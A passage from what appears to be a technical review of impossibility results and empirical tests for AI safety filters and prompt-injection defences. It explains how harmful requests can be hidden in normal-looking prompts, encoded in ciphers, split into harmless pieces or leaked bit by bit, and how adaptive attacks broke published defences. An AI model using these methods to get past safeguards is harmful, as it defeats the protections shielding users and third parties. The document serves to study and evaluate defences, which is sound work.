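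With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route of repeated squaring modulo n gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The shortcut uses the factors of n. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but a real puzzle uses an n with hundreds of digits.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent prompt. If a language model would open a prompt with "Hi" or "Hello" equally often, its random draw works like a coin toss between them. The attacker uses the same language model but replaces the coin tosses with the bits of the puzzle and the encrypted request. To anyone who can't solve the puzzle in time, these bits look random, so the prompt looks like any other prompt from that language model. A recipient who knows the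 language model can work back from the words to the bits. (Most choices are not even bets, and much of the technical work goes into recovering the bits in those cases.)

In the theorem, G is any program that writes sufficiently varied harmless prompts. If time-lock puzzles are secure, there is a model M′ and an attacker's program G′, about as fast as G, for which three things hold:

- Prompts from G′ make M′ carry out the hidden request.
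- On almost all prompts from G, M′ behaves exactly like an ordinary model.
- A filter that runs much faster than M′ can barely do better than guessing when it has to tell prompts from G′ and G apart.

The filter therefore has to let the harmful prompts through or block harmless ones too, which deals with the filter that blocks everything.

### How much the locked prompt proves

The theorem requires a large gap in computing power. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model t steps and the filter t^ε, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model that takes a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to about a million steps. The theorem does not cover a filter a tenth the size of its model, because that gap is too small. Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability, which goes further than their proof.

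The model M′ is also one that no developer would build by accident. It checks the word choices in every prompt for a hidden puzzle, spends a long time solving any it finds, and obeys the result. Ball and colleagues reply that a regulator or other outsider may have to filter a model without access to its weights, and that such a filter has to work for every possible model. They add that some flaws that first looked contrived have later caused real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

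The reply works for an outsider who wants a guarantee about a model from an untrusted developer, because the developer could have built in the hidden mode. An operator who controls training has less reason to worry about it. The theorem shows that some models defeat weak filters, but not that any particular model does.

Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with real filters. They took 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, disguised them with simple ciphers, and had the model decode each one before answering. The share that got past Llama Guard 2, a filter from 2024, rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the cipher. They also give two examples in which the method worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. These results support the idea that a model can decode text that a small filter cannot. But enciphered text looks nothing like an ordinary prompt, so a filter could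 block it without decoding it, which the theorem's construction prevents.

### What would break the cryptography

Anyone who can factor n quickly can use the same shortcut as the puzzle's creator, so progress in factoring could make the puzzle quick to solve. A flaw in a digital-signature scheme would not by itself affect the puzzle, which does not use signatures. Faster factoring of numbers of one size would weaken puzzles of that size, but a filter would still have to factor n within its time limit, and the attacker could choose a longer n. The theorem depends on puzzles staying hard as n grows, which a weakness at one size does not refute.

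A fast general factoring method or a large quantum computer would break this puzzle. Researchers have built other time-lock puzzles on the learning with errors problem, which may withstand quantum computers. Ball and colleagues' 2025 proof needs a puzzle that looks random, so they left open whether it would work with these puzzles. In their 2026 version, they state that any time-lock puzzle can be made to look random if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). The result therefore no longer depends on factoring alone.

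A version of the theorem holds without time-lock puzzles if the model shares a secret key with the attacker. It needs only one-way functions, and it applies to every filter that runs in a feasible amount of time, including filters more powerful than the model. A random key as long as the message is enough to hide a single prompt, with no cryptographic assumption. But this version requires the attacker to be working with the model's developer or with someone who has tampered with the model.

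### Replies whose harm appears later

An output filter can inspect the reply as well as the prompt, and in the theorem about output filters it may also have more computing power than the model. For every model M, Ball and colleagues construct a similarly fast model M′ and a measure of harm that rates the replies of M′ as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish these replies from harmless replies by M.

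Here M′ hides a puzzle in the wording of its reply, and the measure of harm solves it. The measure represents the outside world, where people have more time than the filter does. For example, a user might spend a week unlocking a reply that the filter had one second to check. In the formal version, solving the puzzle may take longer than any real user could wait. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle also works, but then the theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the user.

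Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore applies only to replies whose harm takes more computation to discover than the filter has available, which excludes a recipe for a poison in plain English. They also give a more ordinary example, a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of clients. Such a plan may be hard to judge even if it contains no hidden puzzle, but the proof does not establish how hard.

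### Judging a program by what it does

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues studied filters that judge text by its meaning, in contrast to filters that check only its form, such as by searching for banned words. They expanded the argument in *Position* (2024).

Language models write computer programs, and a filter may have to decide whether a program is malicious. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can correctly answer this kind of question for every program. The theorem applies to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

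No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "boo", because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. For any program Q, we could build a new one that runs Q without showing its output, then prints "boo". The new program prints "boo" exactly when Q stops, so the algorithm would reveal whether Q stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

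The theorem assumes unlimited memory and running time, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not technically apply to real computers. If a program may run for at most a million steps, a checker can run it that long and look at the result. But the program may behave differently on each input, and one that reads 20 eight-bit characters has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸, far too many to try. A limit on length and time therefore makes the question answerable in principle, but finding the answer can still be impractical. Glukhov and colleagues cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem remains hard.

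A filter doesn't have to be right every time, because it can block every program it cannot verify. In a simple programming language, for example, a filter could allow only programs with no command for deleting files. It would block some harmless programs, such as one whose delete command never runs, but it would never pass a program that deletes files. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that makes no mistakes, but not one that errs only by blocking harmless programs. How useful such a filter is depends on the task.

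### Text in a private code

Glukhov and colleagues have another theorem that holds even when text has a maximum length. It requires that if a text is forbidden, any encoded version that the recipient knows how to decode is forbidden too. It also assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows. Under these conditions, an output filter must forbid either everything or nothing.

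The proof starts with any forbidden text, such as a recipe for a poison, and any allowed text, such as "It is sunny today". A code exists that turns the recipe into the allowed sentence. A user who knows this code can recover the recipe from the sentence, so the filter has to forbid the sentence. The same argument applies to every other allowed text, so the filter has to forbid all text.

But nobody can set up this particular code without already having the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know the forbidden text in advance, so they need a cipher that works on any text. An ordinary cipher produces scrambled output, which a filter can block, though this also blocks some legitimate uses, such as encoded files. Hiding the message in normal-looking text, as Ball and colleagues do, avoids scrambled output but is much harder for the model.

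The theorem also covers only filters that inspect just the output. A filter that inspects the whole conversation has access to the instruction to use a code, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply to such a filter. They argue that what a complicated instruction will make the model do can be undecidable, again by Rice's theorem. As with programs, though, a filter could block instructions that it cannot interpret.

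In the most extreme case, the filter allows only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". Each reply can still carry one bit, so a user who gets the model to report a forbidden text bit by bit can rebuild it. A text of 2,000 characters at eight bits each takes 16,000 replies. This assumes that the model complies with the requests and no input filter blocks them.

Limiting the total length of a model's replies does help here. A user who gets only 100 yes-or-no replies can learn at most 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters. An ordinary chatbot can't use such a limit, because a single page of text carries thousands of bits and users may open several accounts. Such a limit is more practical for a model with a narrow job, such as one that only approves or rejects applications.

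### Harmless pieces of a harmful whole

An attacker can also build something harmful without asking for anything forbidden. Ransomware, for example, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, but many of its parts have ordinary uses; backup software also searches folders and encrypts files. An attacker can request these parts in separate conversations, where each request looks innocent, and then assemble them. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt.

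A filter that judges each reply separately, however accurate it is, cannot catch a user who splits a harmful request into harmless pieces, because each reply is harmless by itself. A filter that compares a user's conversations has a better chance, but the user can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Shortening the replies doesn't prevent the attack either, because the user can ask for more pieces.

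The attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers. In the extreme case, any text can be assembled from single letters, but someone who knows which letters to request already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues therefore think the practical risk has to be judged case by case. The attack should be most useful for harms made up of many routine parts, where the model mainly saves the attacker time. If the hard part of a task is one piece of rare knowledge, a filter can treat that piece itself as forbidden.

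Narrowing the definition of harm makes the problem easier for the same reason. A ban on anything that could contribute to a crime would cover almost every fact about chemistry or computers, while a short list of severe harms leaves fewer combinations to watch for. Limiting how the output can be used can also help. For instance, when a model's replies are commands for an email program, the program may have no way to combine harmless commands into a harmful action.

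### The argument from Gödel

Vassilev (2025) makes the broadest claim, arguing in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST and co-author of its taxonomy of attacks. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST announced it in June as a mathematical proof and said it implies that, for any AI system, some prompt can get past the guardrails.

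The argument builds on Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a version that Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the lengths of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but usually no program much shorter than the record can print a record of a million coin tosses. Chaitin showed that, for a particular long string, it is almost always impossible to prove that no much shorter program can print it.

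Suppose a proof checker could confirm that no program of a million bits or fewer prints a certain string. Someone could then write a program that searches all strings and possible proofs until it finds such a string with a valid proof, and then prints the string. The search code might take 10,000 bits, plus 20 bits for the number one million. This 10,020-bit program would print a string that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

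Vassilev applies Chaitin's argument to the set of prompts that a policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The set is infinite, because adding a harmless opening to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that should also be blocked. It therefore contains some prompt x that only programs longer than n bits can print, but the checker cannot verify this fact about x. Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

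That conclusion does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print x, not whether x is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that prints it. The proof also takes x from the prompts that the policy already blocks, so it never produces a harmful prompt that gets through.

The theorem about unprovable statements does not imply that every filter has a gap. It applies to a filter that blocks everything, because that filter blocks infinitely many prompts, yet no prompt can evade it. The same is true of the filter on a bank's assistant that accepts only fifty prewritten questions and blocks all other text. Vassilev does not discuss either case.

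The analogy with Gödel fails for a related reason. A filter can block any prompt it cannot show to be harmless, whereas mathematicians can't call a statement false just because they haven't proved it. Blocking those prompts makes the system less useful, but the proof doesn't require the system to be useful.

Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for real models, whose context windows limit the length of a prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are about 10⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. If each has a right decision, a table listing every prompt with its decision would be a finite set of guardrails that never fails. Nobody could build such a table, and Vassilev notes that Earth lacks the resources even to test every prompt, but these practical limits do not show that a perfect filter is impossible in principle. The proof of this version also counts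 a case in which the statement about x is false, although the theorem guarantees a true one.

Every useful filter for a general chatbot may still have gaps. The paper's examples of role-play, metaphor and ambiguous wording make this plausible, as do the experimental results. To prove it, one would have to define harm separately from what the filter blocks and require the filter to let harmless prompts through, as Ball and colleagues do. Even without a proof, the experimental results support NIST's advice to keep testing and updating guardrails.

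### Wrappers that rewrite prompts

Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt and pass the new version to the model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, call such a component a wrapper and prove that it cannot have three desirable properties at once. Their framework gives each prompt x a score f(x) for how unsafe the model's response to it is, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. D(x) is the rewritten prompt. The three properties are:

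- The wrapper is continuous, so a small enough change to the prompt makes only a small change to the rewritten prompt.
- It preserves usefulness by leaving every safe prompt exactly as it was.
- It is complete, so every rewritten prompt scores below τ.

The theorem assumes that scores vary continuously, that some prompts score below τ and others above it, and that the prompts form a connected space, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces. The numbers from 0 to 1 form such a space. In the example below, each of these numbers stands for a prompt whose score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. The table shows where three wrappers, each with two of the three properties, send five of these prompts.

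| Original prompt | Continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged | Leaves safe prompts unchanged, complete | Continuous, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.196 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.36 |

The wrapper in the second column keeps every number up to 0.5 and replaces each larger number x with 1 − x. It has to leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged because they are safe. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not below the threshold. The wrapper in the third column avoids this by jumping to 0 at the threshold, so it is not continuous. The wrapper in the last column multiplies every number by 0.4, which changes the safe prompts.

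The unavoidable failure can be very small. The wrapper in the second column makes every prompt above 0.5 safe and fails only at exactly 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is "true but harmless" if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign. An operator can therefore reduce the problem by setting the threshold well below the level at which real harm begins.

A stronger theorem shows that some clearly unsafe prompts remain, but it needs a further condition. Let K be the largest factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts. Let ℓ be the largest change in score per unit of distance between a prompt and its rewritten version. If the score rises from the threshold by more than ℓ(K + 1) per unit of distance in some direction, some nearby prompts will still score above the threshold after the wrapper rewrites them. The wrapper in the second column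 has K = 1 and ℓ = 1, so the score would have to rise at a rate above 2. It rises at a rate of 1, so the theorem does not apply.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, using a grid with one axis for how indirect a prompt was and the other for how strongly it appealed to authority. Of the 82 grid cells with data, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated a continuous wrapper that moved prompts almost sideways, with only a slight push towards safety. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did. This result is weak evidence about serious defences, because the wrapper was designed to push so weakly. On the same grid, simulated wrappers that could jump left 55 cells unsafe when limited to one step and none when allowed eight.

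The continuity requirement also fits text poorly. No prompt lies halfway between "bake a cake" and "bake a pie", so actual strings do not form a connected space. To apply the theorem, Bhatt and colleagues fill the gaps between prompts with a continuous space. The point where the wrapper must fail may then lie in a gap and correspond to no text that anyone could send.

They also prove a version for a finite set of prompts that doesn't assume continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must send at least two different prompts to the same result, because an unsafe prompt u becomes some safe prompt s, and s is left unchanged. This hardly limits a defender, since replacing every harmful prompt with the same harmless one is a good defence. But any record of attempted attacks has to come from the original prompts, because the rewritten ones no longer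 show which were attacks.

Bhatt and colleagues formalised the theory in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The files contain about 360 theorems and leave no proof unfinished. This settles that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It cannot settle whether a real defence meets the assumptions, and Bhatt and colleagues list many that fall outside them:

- training the model to behave safely, or changing its architecture
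- blocklists, classifiers that make a yes-or-no decision, and other defences that are not continuous
- output filters, combinations of several defences, and review by people
- systems that adjust their threshold, and systems that may reject or redirect a prompt

Most filters around commercial chatbots either pass a prompt or block it, so the theorem does not cover them. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists input classifiers among the defences with the structure that the theorem rules out.

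### What an attacker could take from each result

For each argument, the table separates the existence of attacks from an attacker's ability to find them.

| Result | What it proves | Which systems it covers | Do attacks exist, or can attackers find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues, input filters | Some harmful prompts are indistinguishable from harmless ones | Filters much faster than the model, if time-lock puzzles are secure and the model solves and obeys hidden puzzles | Attackers can write them quickly, but only for a model built this way |
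| Ball and colleagues, output filters | Some harmful replies are indistinguishable from harmless ones | All efficient filters, when discovering the harm takes more computation than the filter can do | A specially built model can produce such replies; the proof gives no attack on existing models |
| Glukhov and colleagues, programs | No checker judges every program's behaviour correctly | Programs with unlimited memory and running time | Misjudged programs exist, but attackers may not be able to find or use them |
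| Glukhov and colleagues, private codes | A filter that must block every coded form of a forbidden text must block everything or nothing | Filters that inspect only the output, around models that can apply any code | Suitable codes exist; a general cipher is a practical method if the model complies and the filter passes scrambled text |
| Glukhov and colleagues, harmless pieces | Separately harmless replies can add up to a harmful whole | Any filter that judges each reply separately | Attackers can do this if they know how to divide the task and assemble the answers |
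| Vassilev | Some true statements about the programs that print blocked prompts are unprovable | Any proof checker, with prompts of unlimited length | Neither; the proof does not show that any harmful prompt gets through |
| Bhatt and colleagues | A continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must fail at the threshold | Wrappers that rewrite prompts in a connected space | A point of failure exists, but it may be harmless or correspond to no real text |

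## Defences that were broken, and defences that come with a proof

Theorems seldom settle whether a particular defence works, so the evidence has to come from tests. But researchers have repeatedly reported near-perfect results for defences that others soon broke, usually because the original tests used only attacks older than the defence. A smaller group of defences comes with a mathematical proof that no attack can beat them within certain narrow limits.

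### What a fair test requires

A static test uses attacks written before the defence existed, so none of them were designed to defeat it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that a prompt from a fixed set never changes in response to the defence. An attacker who reads each reply can learn what the defence blocks and what it lets through.

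Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set out what an adaptive test involves. The tester designs the attack after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is limited only by the stated threat model. If the developers change the defence, someone has to attack the new version too. The tester should count the defence as beaten on an input if any attack succeeds on it. If three attacks each succeed on 30% of inputs, with no overlap, an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 90%.

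Test results depend heavily on the quality of the attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the team's own attack succeeded in 6 with a budget of 25 queries to the model. Xu and colleagues add that the success rate alone can mislead, because an attack with a high rate may not work consistently from one run to the next.

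An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence's strength. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, tried an automated attack that learns from its own successes. The attack earned no reward against most of its models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not report this failure as evidence of robustness.

### Nine image defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand white-box attackers but had no proof. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients. A gradient lists how much the network's error would change if each input value rose slightly, and standard attacks follow it step by step. These seven defences made the gradient useless for finding the network's mistakes but did not remove the mistakes.

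The defences obstructed gradient-based attacks in three ways. Some converted the image into a coarse code, so a tiny change to a pixel had either no effect or a sudden one. Others altered the image or the network at random, so the gradient differed on every run. The rest passed the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. The team recovered a usable gradient in each case, for example by substituting a smooth approximation for the coarse code or by averaging over many random runs. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

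One of the broken defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

Another defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' attack, but only 30% under the new attack. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust because the designers had trained it against an attack that the encoding weakened.

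The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, and their original claims held up.

Some signs of a faulty test are easy to check for. An attacker who is allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed, since nothing of the original has to remain. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is faulty. An attacker without the model's weights should also never do better than one who has them.

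### Twelve language-model defences from 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same for language models in October 2025. They chose twelve defences and attacked each with whichever of their methods seemed most promising. One method used gradients, another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third evolved prompts through many small revisions. Each of these automated methods proposed candidates, scored them and used the scores to propose better ones. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 people.

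| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark outside text, repeat the user's task or add safety wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% on Meta-SecAlign, 100% on the others |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% on PIGuard, above 90% on the others |
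| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case on Data Sentinel, 95% on MELON |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, for example, let through as few as 1% of the attacks built into a standard benchmark.

Keeping the design of MELON secret gives it only limited protection. This defence runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If both runs produce the same action, the action probably came from an instruction in the outside text. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this design, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew it.

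Contest participants did even better than the automated search, succeeding in 100% of a selected set of scenarios compared with 69%. However, a scenario was included in the 100% if any participant broke it, so that figure does not show what one skilled person could do.

The attackers could use large amounts of computing power, and against filters they saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service could withhold. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and did not measure how hard it was. Their results therefore show that a well-equipped team can find inputs that defeat these defences, but give little idea of how difficult this would be for an ordinary criminal. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

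Zhan and colleagues had reached a similar result earlier in 2025. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), they tested eight defences against prompt injection and got past each one in more than half of their attempts.

### Defences that have faced adaptive attacks since

A few newer defences have done better, although the tests are small. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports the most encouraging result for a trained defence. Its method, RETA, trains an agent to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's task, instead of judging whether the outside text looks like an attack. Another model generated the training attacks and received extra reward for strategies that earlier attacks had not used.

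Six adaptive attacks on RETA each succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, and the average success rates on two small models were 2.92% and 3.75%. But RETA's own developers ran the tests, with only 40 cases per model, so one more success would raise an attack's rate on a model by 2.5 points.

The same team tested seven older defences on one of the models. On average across the defences, the most successful static attack on each worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, since the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive one covers 40 drawn from those where the model was vulnerable.

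Deterministic controls outside the model might be harder to beat, because persuading the model does not change the rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that researchers have tested these controls mostly on static benchmarks, as they did with the defences that were later broken. They ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each of an agent's attempted actions against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used one small model and one handwritten attack template, and they say the result is consistent with the hypothesis that such controls are harder to beat but does not establish it.

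*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test, with nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks. The attacker was an AI agent that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from the defended model. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This task suits code unusually well because a program can search a reply for a secret it already has, but it cannot recognise dangerous advice that way.

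Models without a perfect outside check can still be beaten. In the agent-swarm tests, the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when it had the full budget.

### Go programs stronger than any human

The board game Go can test whether models stop making such mistakes as they become more capable, because the best programs play far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it examines before each move.

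The team trained opponents by having them repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. The first opponent learned to trick KataGo into ending games it was losing on points. After training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training had used, this opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

The team then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from ending games early, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. But when they trained a new opponent against this version, it exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

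Training this second opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The opponent loses to amateur Go players. Its strategy is simple enough that a Go expert on the team learned it from game records and then, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

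KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by including ring positions in its training. The old opponent then won none of 50 games against an updated version that used a little search. After further training, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They trained fresh opponents against later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training, a version that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a different kind of neural network.

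| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91%, with a trick that does not use rings |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
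| Program with a vision-transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different opponents, so they do not show how search affects any one attack. The opponent that won 81% of games at 512 positions won 4% at 4,096. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program.

After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier opponents at most search settings. It still lost to new variants of the ring, which people found only slightly different and no harder to handle.

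A program's average strength depends on the positions that normally arise in its games. KataGo learns by playing against itself, which probably produces few large rings of stones. An attacker can deliberately play for these rings, and the program's strength in other positions then doesn't help. Go should also be a favourable case for robustness, because there are few legal moves, the rules settle who has won, and playing well against attackers does not conflict with playing well in general. The Go results are therefore strong evidence that high average ability does not by itself make a system reliable in the worst case.

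The Go results are weaker evidence about how language models will develop. All the Go programs learned by self-play, which may cause the weakness. The defences also increased the computation needed for an attack, and Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could put an attack on KataGo out of practical reach. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Over nine rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks could help defenders.

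### A proof from a vote among noisy copies

Certified robustness avoids the cycle of defence and attack by proving that no change within a stated set can alter a model's decision on a given input. The main method for large image networks has been randomised smoothing, which adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows exactly how large a change this method can withstand.

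Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies "panda". An attacker then shifts the original image by δ. The proof establishes how far the 99% could fall under the worst possible network.

Only the noise in the direction of the shift matters. It follows a bell curve, which the shift slides sideways. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the worst network answers "panda" everywhere except beyond a flat boundary that cuts off the last 1% of the curve on the side the attacker is pushing towards. This boundary lies 2.326σ from the curve's original centre, because 99% of a bell curve falls below that point. As long as the shift is shorter than 2.326σ, the centre stays on the "panda" side, and more than half of the noisy copies keep that label.

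In general, if a share p of the copies gets the majority label, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. After a shift of length 1.0, even the worst network labels 63% of the copies "panda". After a shift of 1.2, it may label only 47% of them that way, and the vote can change.

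The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size or design. The formula also can't be improved without more information, because for every longer shift some network with the same 99% majority would change its answer.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a change of that length is enough to turn one value from black to white. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, it changes each by less than one of 255 brightness steps. In the usual ImageNet benchmark, an attacker can change every value by four steps, which allows a change of length up to 6.1.

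The noise also makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' best system for a radius of 1.0 labelled 57% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly and could certify the correct label for 37%. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the team estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Certifying an image this way took 110 seconds and left a chance of up to 0.1% that the stated radius was wrong.

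A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the network misclassifies the original panda as a gibbon, the system can certify "gibbon".

### Removing words from a prompt

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave a proof for text without using noise. Their method, erase-and-check, protects a filter against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request, as Zou and colleagues did with nonsense strings.

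Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. If the filter flags any of these 21 versions, the method blocks the prompt. If the attacker added 13 tokens, the version with 13 removed is the original request. So if the filter flags the original request, the method must also block the attacked prompt, whichever tokens the attacker chose. The method needs only 21 checks because it removes the added tokens instead of testing every string the attacker could have added.

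The number of checks rises quickly when the attacker has more freedom. If the 20 extra tokens form one block anywhere in a 120-token prompt, about 2,200 checks are enough. If the attacker may scatter three tokens through a request of 100 tokens, the method has to try removing every possible set of up to three tokens from the resulting 103:

1 + 103 + 5,253 + 176,851 = 182,208.

For 20 scattered tokens in a 120-token prompt, the number exceeds 10²².

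Each check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 182,208 checks would block practically all of them. Real mistakes are not independent, and training can reduce them. Kumar and colleagues trained a small filter to treat shortened harmless prompts as harmless. Even when the method removed up to six scattered tokens, it passed 99.2% of 120 harmless test prompts, but it took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

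The guarantee is only as good as the filter's accuracy on harmful requests without any attack. This was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 requests with the small trained filter. The 100% holds only for those test requests, and the proof gives no protection against a new kind of harm that the filter doesn't recognise in plain words.

Kumar and colleagues also tried shortcuts that lack the guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened versions, caught more than 90% of attacked prompts. But they designed those attacks to fool the filter by itself, so the result does not show how well the shortcut would work against an attacker who knew about it.

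### Why the proofs stop at small changes

Erase-and-check works because removing the added tokens restores the original request, which the filter can detect. If an attacker instead paraphrases the request, for example as a scene in a play, or puts it into a cipher, removing tokens can't restore the original.

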